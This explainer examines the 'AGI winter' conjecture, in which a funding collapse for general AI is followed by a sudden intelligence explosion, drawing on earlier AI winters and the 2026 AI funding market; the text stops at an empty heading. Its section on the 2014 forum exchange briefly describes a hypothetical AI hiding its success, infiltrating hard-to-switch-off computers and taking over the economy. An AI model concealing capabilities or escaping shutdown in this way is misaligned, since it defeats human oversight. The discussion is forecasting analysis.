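# The AGI winter scenario: a funding collapse, a turn to narrow AI, and a sudden intelligence explosion afterwards

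## The scenario and how it was first put

The AGI winter scenario is a conjecture about the order in which advances in artificial intelligence (AI) might arrive. In this scenario, programmes that aim at the full range of human intellectual ability disappoint their backers, who move their money to systems built for single tasks. Those systems improve until each one beats every human in its field. Then someone makes the one discovery that general AI had lacked. Because much of the other technology it needs already exists, a system far beyond human ability follows within months or less, too fast for governments, companies or safety researchers to prepare. A participant in an online reading group first proposed the scenario in two short comments in September 2014.

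### The basic terms

Narrow AI means an AI system built for one field or task, however good it is there. The term in older texts, including most of the 2014 discussion, is "weak AI". The classic examples are programs that play board games. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), the announcement of Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, lists games that computers had already mastered: noughts and crosses in 1952, draughts in 1994 and chess in 1997. The chess machine, IBM's Deep Blue, could only play chess.

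Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the intellectual work people can do. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the discussion thread in which the scenario appeared, used a self-driving car to illustrate the difference between AGI and narrow AI. The car can plan many routes, but if its owner tells it to go from California to Japan, it will not start building a boat. An AGI given the same instruction would look for a ferry or a flight, and would look for a boatyard if it found neither.

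Superintelligence is ability far above that of the best humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition, reproduced in LessWrong's *Superintelligence* entry, required it in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. The scenario also uses the word more narrowly, for ability at that level in only one field. Chess programs had already reached that level by 2014. A commenter in a later thread of the same reading group, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), reported that a grandmaster helped by an older chess program lost a match to the best program of the day, 3.5 to 0.5.

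Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and "sudden" here means that it takes months or less. For example, a laboratory might have a system about as good as its own staff in January and one far better than any living scientist by April. A transition that took twenty years would be slow. Few AI researchers expected a sudden takeoff in 2014. In the surveys that the reading group discussed, they gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75% chance within thirty years.

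An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI improving AI, with each gain speeding up the next. For example, a system finds a better way to train AI systems, and the successor trained that way finds the next improvement sooner. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. He argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself, which could then do the same.

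An AI winter is a period when funding and interest fall sharply across all of AI. The field has been through two. In an AGI winter, funding collapses only for general AI, while funding for narrow AI continues.

### The 2014 exchange

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about what happens when machines surpass people in general intelligence, went on sale in the United States in early September 2014. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, set up a reading group for it. The Kurzweil Library's notice of the event, *Superintelligence reading group* (2014), credits the news to Katja Grace, a research assistant at MIRI. In her own announcement, also titled *Superintelligence reading group*, Grace said that a new discussion would open every Monday from 15 September on LessWrong, a forum whose members had argued about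 AI risk for years. The second Monday's subject was forecasting.

The group had survey results in which the median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. One question for the group was how much the small chance of arrival by 2022 should worry people.

One participant answered that an early arrival would be less dangerous. In 2022, the participant argued, very few supercomputers would be able to run such a system. The system would depend on human industry for its hardware, since making chips takes extremely expensive equipment, and people could still switch it off. A secret project at an intelligence agency or a financial firm might succeed without anyone noticing, and the system might even hide its success, but it could not gain enough momentum to prevent a shutdown.

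The participant saw a much higher risk in a further AI winter. By the end of one, everything would be in place except what the comment called the "holy grail of intelligent software". There would be plenty of spare computing capacity and "nanoassembly makers", hypothetical machines that build objects from molecular parts. Even a badly written self-improving AI could then repair its own inefficiency and jump straight to superintelligence, with billions of computers able to run it. The participant thought these computers would be easy to infiltrate and nearly impossible to switch off, because daily life would depend on them.

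Narrow AI is not part of this first version. The danger comes from hardware and factories that accumulate for other reasons while the software lags. The scenario is also incomplete, because a winter across the whole field might slow the spread of the machines that the late-arriving AGI is supposed to seize.

After an objection on the hardware point, the same participant explained that "AI winter" had meant "AGI winter" and revised the argument. The participant named three efforts that might fail: Andrew Ng's work at the Chinese search company Baidu, Ray Kurzweil's at Google, and the Human Brain Project, a European programme to simulate the brain. If they produced no fundamental understanding, their backers could move their AGI funding to less risky narrow projects. Narrow systems would then become superintelligent in their own domains, and nothing further would happen until some small stimulus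 set off the intelligence explosion. That stimulus could come from a small project with no capacity to build safeguards. The participant proposed keeping AGI research, and research on controlling AGI, well funded while money was easy to find.

The revision fills the gap in the first version, though the participant did not point this out. Narrow AI also needs computers, so someone keeps paying for them through the AGI winter.

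The second comment uses two images, the first of which is superheated water. Water in a clean, smooth vessel can pass its boiling point without boiling, because steam has to begin as a bubble and surface tension collapses very small bubbles. A bubble of radius *r* survives only if the vapour pressure inside exceeds the pressure outside by more than 2γ/*r*, where γ is the surface tension. At 105 °C and ordinary air pressure, bubbles with a radius below about 0.006 mm collapse. Larger bubbles can form on a grain of salt, and the water may then boil explosively. The grain adds almost no energy. The heat is already in the water, so a tiny cause can have a violent effect, and the longer the water has been heating undisturbed, the more violent the effect.

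The second image is a radar chart, which the participant called a spiderweb chart. Each skill has its own axis running out from a common centre, and a system's scores are marked on the axes and joined to form an outline. An all-round human would have a roughly round outline, while a narrow system has one or a few long spikes and almost nothing elsewhere. When many narrow systems are drawn on the same chart, their spikes reach far outside the human outline in many directions, but no single system fills the space between them. The fear is that one system will appear that does fill it. The intelligence explosion would then start with a system already far above human level in every field where a narrow system existed, rather than near human level as in the usual account.

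The radar chart gives a reason to doubt the water image's assumption that stored-up ability can be released all at once. Heat is all of one kind, so any of it can turn water into steam, but skills may not be interchangeable in this way. Superhuman chess ability is of no obvious use in designing a drug, and a chart of separate spikes has no axis for the ability to choose among specialists and combine their work.

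### The five links

Taken apart, the argument has five links. Each one assumes more than the comments spell out.

1. Collapse. Funding for general AI falls sharply. The programmes must disappoint, and they must do so for a particular reason, the lack of an idea. If they merely needed more computers, growing hardware would cure the trouble by degrees and there would be nothing left to release suddenly. Backers must also be able to tell general AI from narrow AI, or they will abandon both.

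2. Diversion. The money stays within AI and goes to narrow projects. This assumes that investors and governments blame the general ambition for the failure and keep their faith in the technology. Bostrom's book quotes an observation by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson that points the same way: caution among AI researchers, who wanted to stay respectable after earlier predictions had failed, led them to concentrate more on "weak AI" and less on human-level machines. Nilsson was describing what researchers chose to work on, however, and the scenario needs the people with the money to choose likewise.

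3. Narrow superintelligence. Specialised systems overtake the best humans in many fields and still remain narrow. Progress in a field must therefore be possible without general understanding, even in fields much messier than chess. The fields also have to matter, since superhuman skill at programming or engineering would make a later general system far more dangerous than superhuman skill at board games. Another participant in the thread thought that narrow ability might be enough by itself. A trading system could take over the world economy in a day, or a military one could defeat a country, while lacking most human abilities, because what counts is whether a machine can outwit people. If that is right, the catastrophe needs no general AI, and the remaining two links drop out.

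4. Build-up. While general AI stands still, resources accumulate that it could put to use at once. The usual word for such a stock is an overhang, and its main component is compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Five weeks after the AGI-winter thread opened, Katja Grace asked the group why anyone should expect intelligence to explode when invested money merely grows at a steady rate. A participant called SteveG pointed to hardware: when a new AI technology appears, many times the computers it needs already exist. Another suggested that there might be enough hardware already, and that the world was only waiting for the "spark of new algorithm". Both answers assume that the existing machines suit the new software and that it can get hold of them, by purchase or by theft.

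5. Trigger. Someone finds the missing piece, a discovery without which general AI does not work and with which it soon does. It has to be a single discovery, or nearly so, because a dozen partial ones spread over a decade would give a dozen warnings. It has to be cheap enough for a small group to make. And the system that results has to improve faster than anyone can respond, in a world where, as one sceptic in the thread remarked, people would have all those narrow AIs and their products at their disposal.

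In 2014, people disagreed about whether AI was missing an essential idea. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* compared the field with physics at the start of the twentieth century, when the model of the atom as a little solar system contradicted Maxwell's laws of electricity and magnetism, and nobody could have predicted when quantum mechanics would resolve the problem. The same participant noted that 32.5% of respondents in one of the surveys behind Bostrom's figures had selected "other methods currently completely unknown" as one of the approaches to human-level AI. Others in the field believed that they already had the essential idea and that only engineering remained. On that view, progress comes in steps that outsiders can measure, not in a sudden jump.

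The scenario happens as described only if all five links hold, so it is less likely than the least likely of them. If, for illustration, each link has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about one in three. The added detail makes the scenario easier to picture but also less likely. The participant's first version, with no diversion and no narrow superintelligence, needs only three links and has about a one in two chance on the same assumption.

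The full chain of events comes from forum comments. Nobody in the exchange gave a model, a probability for each step, or a date by which it could be judged wrong. Some commenters doubted that a slowdown in AI would leave more hardware for a newcomer to take over, that narrow skills would stay separate until a late discovery joined them, and that more money for AGI was the right remedy.

Each link has its own literature, and the literature on the trigger is the most contentious. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had a book-length debate, later published by MIRI, over whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2013 in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he complained that nobody had formally modelled smarter agents producing still smarter ones. He cited a 2010 survey by Anders Sandberg,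 a researcher on future technologies, which had found the same gap. The later paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* does not rule out that AI systems could become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks. That claim concerns the speed of a takeoff once it has begun, and leaves open whether an earlier funding collapse would make a fast one more likely.

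## Where the money went in the two earlier AI winters

Histories of AI usually date its two winters to 1974–80 and 1987–93. Both followed large unmet promises, so they are the natural test of the scenario's first two steps, in which funding for general AI collapses when its programmes disappoint and the money then moves to narrow AI. The 1970s fit this pattern fairly well, but the late 1980s fit it badly because most of the products that failed were narrow and the main American funder moved much of its money out of AI.

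### The 1970s: cuts to general-purpose work

The early promises were about general ability. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to take over any human function in organisations in much less than 25 years (quoted in the historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, 2023). Results came slowly, and machine translation was the first programme to lose its funding. American agencies had spent about $20 million on it by 1966, when a scientific panel reported that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people.

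In Britain the cuts followed a report by James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI. The Science Research Council, the main source of money for university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI work, and its chairman asked Lighthill for an outside opinion. John McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, wrote that the purpose was to help the council decide on these applications. Haigh writes that it was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country.

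The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided AI research into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people with machines for specific purposes, such as reading printed characters or working out the structure of a molecule. Category C used computers to model the brain and nervous system, and biologists and psychologists could check the models against their data. Category B, which Lighthill called "building robots", was the bridge between them. It covered devices and programs that mimicked human abilities, such as hand-eye coordination or common-sense problem solving, without doing any useful job. Lighthill argued that AI was a single science only if category B really connected the other two.

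He thought it did not. General-purpose programs ran into what he called the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities to search grows so fast that a faster computer hardly helps. If each step allows ten possible actions, a five-step plan has 100,000 variants and a ten-step plan has ten billion. The programs that worked got around this by using a great deal of human knowledge about one problem. His best example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred chemical structures from laboratory measurements. Respected scientists had written to him predicting an all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s, but he judged that goal "as remote as ever".

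Lighthill supported automation and brain modelling, but he thought the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wasted, and he was almost as critical of machine translation. He expected useful work to become tied to the fields where it was applied, while robot-building lost first its prestige and then its funding. This prediction is close to the diversion link and came 42 years before the forum comment. He cited a new £40 million Japanese government programme to automate factory assembly as an example of where money might go.

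Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, objected in the same volume that category B was really basic research, aimed at finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. He doubted that the other two categories could flourish without it. The council's confidence in AI nevertheless collapsed, and no large British programme followed for almost a decade. Lighthill made no costed recommendations, so his report does not show how much money moved.

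Most American money for AI came from the Defense Department's research agency, known as ARPA until the early 1970s and mostly as DARPA since. In the 1960s it let a few laboratories work on largely what they liked. That arrangement ended as much because of politics as because of disappointment with the research. During the Vietnam War many people worried about military influence over universities, and in 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the department to research with a direct and apparent military use. Lighthill's report then prompted the department to set up its own review panel, which raised some of the same doubts.

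The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, reports that DARPA moved money out of robotics and into research tied to military missions. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had built a mobile robot called Shakey and done basic research on planning, language and vision to make it work. Yet after DARPA tightened its management of AI in 1969, the flow of money to its three favourite universities, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, did not "diminish much", though the agency now wanted interim reports and tangible results. But Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, recalled people at DARPA talking of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

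DARPA also ended a narrow programme, which the diversion link does not predict. In 1971 it committed $3 million a year for five years to speech understanding. The official in charge wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers persuaded him to accept 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a few people on a restricted subject. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the target and may have met it, but nobody had settled the details of the test beforehand. Some of DARPA's managers decided that the programme had failed, and the agency cancelled the five-year extension it had planned. IBM and other companies continued their own work.

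Haigh doubts that the 1970s deserve to be called an AI winter. SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. In his view, the cuts fell mainly on a few elite laboratories, whose members later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. But membership figures measure interest rather than funding, so they are compatible with real cuts to the most ambitious projects. On this evidence, the 1970s look like a small AGI winter, decades before anyone used the term, because general-purpose robotics lost funding while the field around it grew.

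### The late 1980s: narrow products fail

Fear of Japan brought large sums back to AI. Japan's trade and industry ministry committed $850 million in 1981 to its Fifth Generation project, which was to produce computers that could converse, translate, interpret pictures and reason. DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme of about $1 billion. DARPA promised three military systems: an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving land vehicle and a system for managing air battles at sea. The programme's historians, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, wrote that its planners imagined a machine that would see, hear, speak and think like a human.

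Private investors mostly funded expert systems, which had a more modest aim. To build one, an engineer interviews a specialist and writes the specialist's knowledge down as several hundred if-then rules, which a program then applies to new cases. The standard success story was XCON, which turned a customer's order for a Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computer into a complete and workable configuration. Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC estimated that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. XCON was narrow AI because its rules covered only DEC's computers.

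The term "AI winter" dates from the height of this boom. At the 1984 meeting of the American AI association, Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel by describing a worst case for 1989. Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles would not run, the Fifth Generation would make no progress, every start-up would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed the discussion. McDermott thought the scenario unlikely, and the panelist from DARPA expected government money to continue.

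The market for Lisp machines collapsed first. These were expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. By 1987 ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun could do the same job for less. Customers switched, and an industry worth about half a billion dollars was gone within a year, for reasons that had little to do with whether AI worked.

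Expert systems were brittle. A small change in knowledge or working practice could make one obsolete, so somebody had to keep rewriting the rules. Companies that had bought the software to save on experts found that they needed to hire new ones to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), and few other companies could afford that.

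The government programmes then declined too. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle project at the end of 1987. Jack Schwarz, who took over the agency's computing office that year, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding deeply. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 with its main goals unmet.

The National Research Council reprinted the best budget figures for the period, which give US federal spending on AI research, including Strategic Computing, in millions of dollars.

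| Year | Basic research | Applied research | Total | Applied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 61.5 | 105.6 | 58% |
| 1985 | 63.1 | 94.0 | 157.1 | 60% |
| 1986 | 81.5 | 170.5 | 252.0 | 68% |
| 1987 | 85.5 | 171.5 | 257.0 | 67% |
| 1988 | 86.0 | 188.0 | 274.0 | 69% |

The series stops just as the cuts were beginning. The only early sign of them is in the agency breakdown, where DARPA's spending on basic AI research falls from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988. The table does show that the move towards applied work came during the boom, while basic research was also growing. Roger Schank of Yale had complained on the 1984 panel that fewer and fewer people were working on the hard scientific problems and more and more were building applications. Money moved to narrow AI in the 1980s because narrow AI appeared to be succeeding, whereas in the scenario it moves because general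 AI has failed.

After the disappointment, DARPA's leaders shifted money for computer research towards high-performance computing rather than narrower AI, according to Roland and Shiman. The new showpieces were problems such as weather modelling. Cyc, the most general project of the decade, outlived most of the narrow AI companies. It was Douglas Lenat's attempt to write down enough everyday knowledge for a machine to learn the rest by reading. An industrial consortium paid for it until 1994, and a private company then took it over.

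### How far narrow AI gained

The best-known evidence for diversion is Nils Nilsson's remark that caution had shifted effort towards "weak AI". In a longer version, which Santilli reproduces on his website, Nilsson explained this caution by imagining his colleagues arguing that AI had at last made solid progress and should not "risk losing our respectability" now. He offered no budget figures. Other senior figures, including Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, felt much the same. They were well placed to notice a change of mood, but they were hardly neutral, having spent their careers on ambitious AI.

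Relabelling makes the funding harder to trace. As McDermott had joked they would, researchers renamed their projects, calling their work informatics, knowledge-based systems or machine learning. Haigh describes how research on neural networks, the basis of nearly all AI today, continued through the winter as machine learning and pattern recognition, because the AI of the 1980s meant hand-written rules. He adds in *Between the Booms* (2024) that until recently people would have classed neural networks as machine learning or big data rather than AI. If a laboratory changes the name on its grant application, statistics show AI funding falling and funding for something else rising, even though the same laboratory is doing the same work with the same money.

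Other evidence suggests that narrow AI did well out of public sight. The number of AI-related patents issued each year in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, though looser rules on patenting algorithms account for part of the increase. The National Research Council observed that the main commercial successes were hard to see because companies had embedded them in larger products. Nilsson's history of the field (2010) gives many examples, including heart monitors that interpret their own recordings and a program that advises doctors on high blood pressure. That program descends from MYCIN, an expert system for blood infections that Stanford researchers began developing in 1972.

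DARPA's later budgets are weak evidence of the same pattern. The information sciences budget, which included the agency's basic AI research, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996. An applied programme for intelligent systems and software received about $60 million in 1995. Both budgets also paid for work outside AI, and without a figure for the applied programme's earlier years, it is unclear whether the money cut from basic research went there.

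Speech recognition is the clearest case of a narrow field that kept its funding. DARPA resumed large-scale work on it in 1984, as part of Strategic Computing, and continued into the late 1990s. After the quarrel over HARPY, DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. Every year the competing teams ran their systems on the same material, so they could all see which methods worked and adopt them. An official could defend a budget far more easily with a falling error rate than with a promise of general intelligence. Critics complained that the contests narrowed the range of ideas people tried.

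Research on self-driving vehicles also produced results that outsiders could check. DARPA had cancelled its own vehicle, but a Carnegie Mellon system it had funded later drove a van from Washington to San Diego. *Artificial Intelligence*, a short case for federal research funding, reports that the system handled all but 52 of the 2,849 miles.

Sutherland objected to Lighthill that applied work depends on basic research, which is a problem for the AGI winter scenario. If he was right, a long AGI winter would eventually leave narrow AI short of ideas, well before it became superhuman in many fields. The 1970s were a weak test of this, since DARPA's three main university laboratories apparently kept most of their money and lost mainly their freedom.

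Researchers who still wanted to build human-level machines had no separate name for their field until the 2000s. Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence" to Ben Goertzel as the title for a collection of essays, which Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007, and the first AGI conference followed in 2008. Before then, no funder had a separate AGI budget to cut. In the 1970s DARPA could move money from robots to military applications, but the goal of general intelligence was spread across everything it supported, including speech and vision. The earlier winters therefore don't clearly show what happens when investors turn against AGI in particular.

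There have been only two AI winters, and the surviving accounts mostly concern the United States and Britain. In South Korea, AI funding rose steadily through the supposed winter of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Funding in the earlier winters came largely from a few government agencies, where one new director could change the direction of a field, while in 2026 private companies and their investors pay most of the cost.

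### How each winter ended

The first winter ended because expert systems offered something that companies would pay for and Japan's project frightened other governments into spending. In Britain, a research council review in September 1982 led to the Alvey programme, which had £350 million for advanced computing. The new money arrived before anyone had solved the problems that Lighthill described, which is one reason the next disappointment came so soon.

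The second winter lasted longer. Haigh counts it as a slump of two decades, and no Turing Award, computing's highest honour, went to work in AI between 1995 and 2010. Not everyone dates it that way. In *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, James Hendler (2008) was already asking whether a new one was coming. Neural networks ended the slump in the 2010s, after a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. This is closer to the late discovery in the scenario, but the researchers behind the breakthrough had been publishing for years under the heading of machine learning.

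Some of the narrow work led directly to general systems. In the early 1970s James and Janet Baker joined DARPA's speech programme at Carnegie Mellon. Most of their colleagues were trying to give the computer grammar and knowledge of the speaker, but the Bakers used statistics, estimating how likely any two or three words were to follow one another in English. If the sound fits both "recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach", such a program picks the sequence that people say more often. The Bakers then moved to IBM, where their system needed about an hour to decode a sentence. In 1997 their company, Dragon Systems, released a product with a 23,000-word vocabulary that ran on ordinary desktop computers.

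A large language model, the kind of system behind today's general-purpose AI, learns from the same basic exercise of predicting the next word from the words before it. It uses a neural network instead of a table of word counts, and many pages of context instead of a word or two. Google researchers introduced the network design that made this practical, the transformer, in 2017 while working on machine translation, which had lost its American funding in 1966.

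This history supports the scenario's idea that narrow research can prepare the way for general AI during a winter, but it gives less support to the idea of a sudden release. About 45 years separate the Bakers' first program from the first language models that could handle a wide range of tasks, and many of the steps between appeared in published papers or commercial products.

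## How funding for general AI could collapse now

### Who pays

The US government spent $274 million on AI research in 1988, just before the cuts of the second winter. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent that much on data centres, chips and other equipment about every three hours, ignoring inflation. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts this capital expenditure at more than $210 billion for the quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Some of the equipment runs shopping sites and office software, but AI accounts for most of the growth.

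Until this year these companies could pay for it all from the cash their businesses generated. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, reported in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, capital spending at the same four firms and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%, so spending was bound to overtake cash flow before long. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), it did so in the second quarter. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. Microsoft still had a surplus of $18.6 billion.

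Outside investors now cover the gap. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is raising $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities. The five firms also sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spending is on course to exceed the money it takes in by $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November. AI developers rent much of their computing power from specialised data-centre firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which investors call neoclouds. These firms borrow money to buy chips and repay the loans from the rent.

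Long contracts connect all these companies. OpenAI has promised to buy about $750 billion of chips and computing power by 2030, roughly fifteen times its present yearly revenue, according to the Chinese-language World Journal's *OpenAI營收踩煞車 AI股反彈踢鐵板 7,500億美元採購承諾牽動供應鏈*. If OpenAI's sales stalled and investors refused to cover its losses, it would delay some of its purchases. Oracle and CoreWeave, which have borrowed to build for OpenAI, would then have less income to pay interest, so lenders would charge them more or stop lending. The two companies would order fewer chips, so Nvidia and AMD would sell less and their shares would fall.

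The funding is circular because the chipmakers also finance their customers. In February Nvidia promised to invest $30 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to use Nvidia systems drawing five gigawatts of power. But in August Nvidia cut a proposed financial guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, as Patrizio (2026) reported in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*.

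The largest firms could absorb much of such a shock. According to third-quarter figures, the four of them generated roughly $180 billion from their operations and had $207 billion in capital spending. If they could not borrow or sell shares, and drew nothing from their reserves, they would have to cut that spending by about an eighth. The real cut would be larger, because some of their cash comes from AI developers who rent their data centres, and because shareholders expect dividends. Even so, the companies with the most to spend depend least on lenders. The forum post *Finance and AI timelines* similarly concludes that in a long market slump, work on the most advanced AI might survive only inside profitable technology giants or with state backing.

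### The market fall since October

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026. The first large fall came on 29 October, when Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion of market value after reporting their results. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 13%. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributes part of the fall to Google's chatbot, Gemini. Because people were reading Gemini's summaries instead of clicking on links, growth in the search revenue that pays for Google's AI slowed to 12%, from 19% at the start of the year.

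A week later, on 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% in a day after voters in the US midterm elections backed limits on data centres. By 25 November investors were also worried about debt. CNA (2026) reported these figures for that day:

| Measure | 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 index | briefly 20% below its record close |
| Philadelphia chip index | more than 43% below its June record |
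| Broadcom shares | 41% below their 2026 high |
| Alphabet shares | about 35% below their mid-year level |
| Anthropic shares | 11% below their offering price of a week earlier |
| CoreWeave bonds due in 2031 | yield of almost 18% |

The bond yield, the return that buyers now demand for holding CoreWeave's debt, is the most serious number in the table. It roughly indicates what the company would pay to borrow more. At 18%, borrowing $1 billion to buy new chips would cost $180 million a year in interest, and chips lose value quickly. The US government was paying about 5% on ten-year debt in early December. The price of insurance against default also reached record highs for Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX, which owns large AI data centres.

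Shares recovered a little, then fell again on 4 December after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. CoreWeave lost 12.2% that day and Oracle 9.5%. Nvidia fell 7.8%, but it was also dealing with a late quarterly report and a Senate hearing on chips that may have reached banned buyers. The Nasdaq closed at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That is about 13% below the peak of 27,722 given in finanzen.at's *Nasdaq Correction* (2026), and close to its level a month earlier. The fall in the broad market amounts to a correction, but chipmakers and indebted data-centre firms have had something closer to a crash.

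Spending has not fallen with share prices. In January the four largest spenders planned capital expenditure of at least $640 billion for the year. By July the plans had risen to $720–745 billion, and at the end of October they were $720–740 billion. Fitzgerald attributes the small reduction to Microsoft, which cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

Companies plan to spend even more in 2027. Alphabet's finance chief told analysts to expect a significant increase, and UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) puts the company's total above $300 billion, up from about $200 billion this year. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion, three times its 2026 figure. Bank of America estimates that the big data-centre operators together could spend as much as $1,163 billion, about $163 billion more than they would generate.

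The big four announced their plans before the November falls, so they may yet change them. OpenAI has shown the first sign of reconsidering. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported just after the elections that the company was discussing whether to revise its expected capacity. By early December, AI companies were still building data centers even though investors had lowered their valuations.

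### Four possible causes

In the 2014 comment, a technical stall causes the collapse. Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, described what a stall might look like in *The prospect of an AI winter* (2023): larger models might stop being better than smaller ones, AI might keep failing on problems unlike its training data, or developers might run out of good data.

AI progress has not stalled as of the end of 2026. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI itself is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The sceptic Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, counters with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where work is messier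 than the standard tests. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete reliably grew far more slowly than the boldest forecasts implied. Naam disputes the speed of progress, but his figures don't show a stall either.

Poor returns are a more immediate danger. AI could keep improving while customers decline to pay what it costs. OpenAI needs to triple its revenue to $105 billion in 2027, but its revenue has not grown for two months. The response to its latest model, GPT-6.2, was muted. In *AI #197*, the AI commentator Zvi found the model more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. This is a problem with the product and only weak evidence about the limits of the technology.

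Other sellers are doing well. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, Amazon's rose 39% to $46 billion, and Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% on the day OpenAI's news pulled down other tech stocks. An analyst in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* thinks customers are probably moving between suppliers rather than leaving the market. The cloud figures fit that reading, but it is less reassuring for Oracle, which has a $300 billion contract with OpenAI and is therefore exposed if OpenAI's customers go elsewhere.

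In a credit squeeze, lenders withdraw even though the technology works and customers pay for it. There are already signs of one. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes AI servers, raised its revenue forecast in late November, but its shares fell 16.3% that day. Traders put the chance of another rise in US interest rates in December at about 95%. The big technology firms also need to borrow more, and Goldman Sachs expects them to take on another $400 billion of debt in 2027. A squeeze would hit the neoclouds first and the independent AI developers next. By itself it would probably not halve total spending, because the big technology firms could still pay for most of their plans. Spending would fall that far only if they decided the plans were no longer worth the money, which is the problem of poor returns again.

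Governments, or the developers themselves, could also slow general AI on purpose. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, links the stock market fall of 5 November to the elections, when the prospect of tighter rules on data centres wiped roughly $2.3 trillion off the value of the Nasdaq-100 companies. The heads of AI companies are discussing restraint too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, setting out the legislation he wants. Such a slowdown would happen because general AI works well enough to worry people, whereas in the scenario funding collapses because general AI disappoints.

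The cause of a collapse matters because only a technical stall would make recovery depend on a new idea. After a credit squeeze or a run of poor returns, thousands of engineers would still know how to build the systems of 2026 but lack the money. Recovery would begin when investors came back, which would be easy to notice. After a deliberate slowdown, somebody would have to lift the restrictions or evade them. Evasion could be secret and sudden, but it would not require a new idea.

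However, the causes can be hard to tell apart. A developer that cannot afford more chips trains smaller models than it had planned, and outsiders may think the methods have stopped working.

### The limit to spending growth

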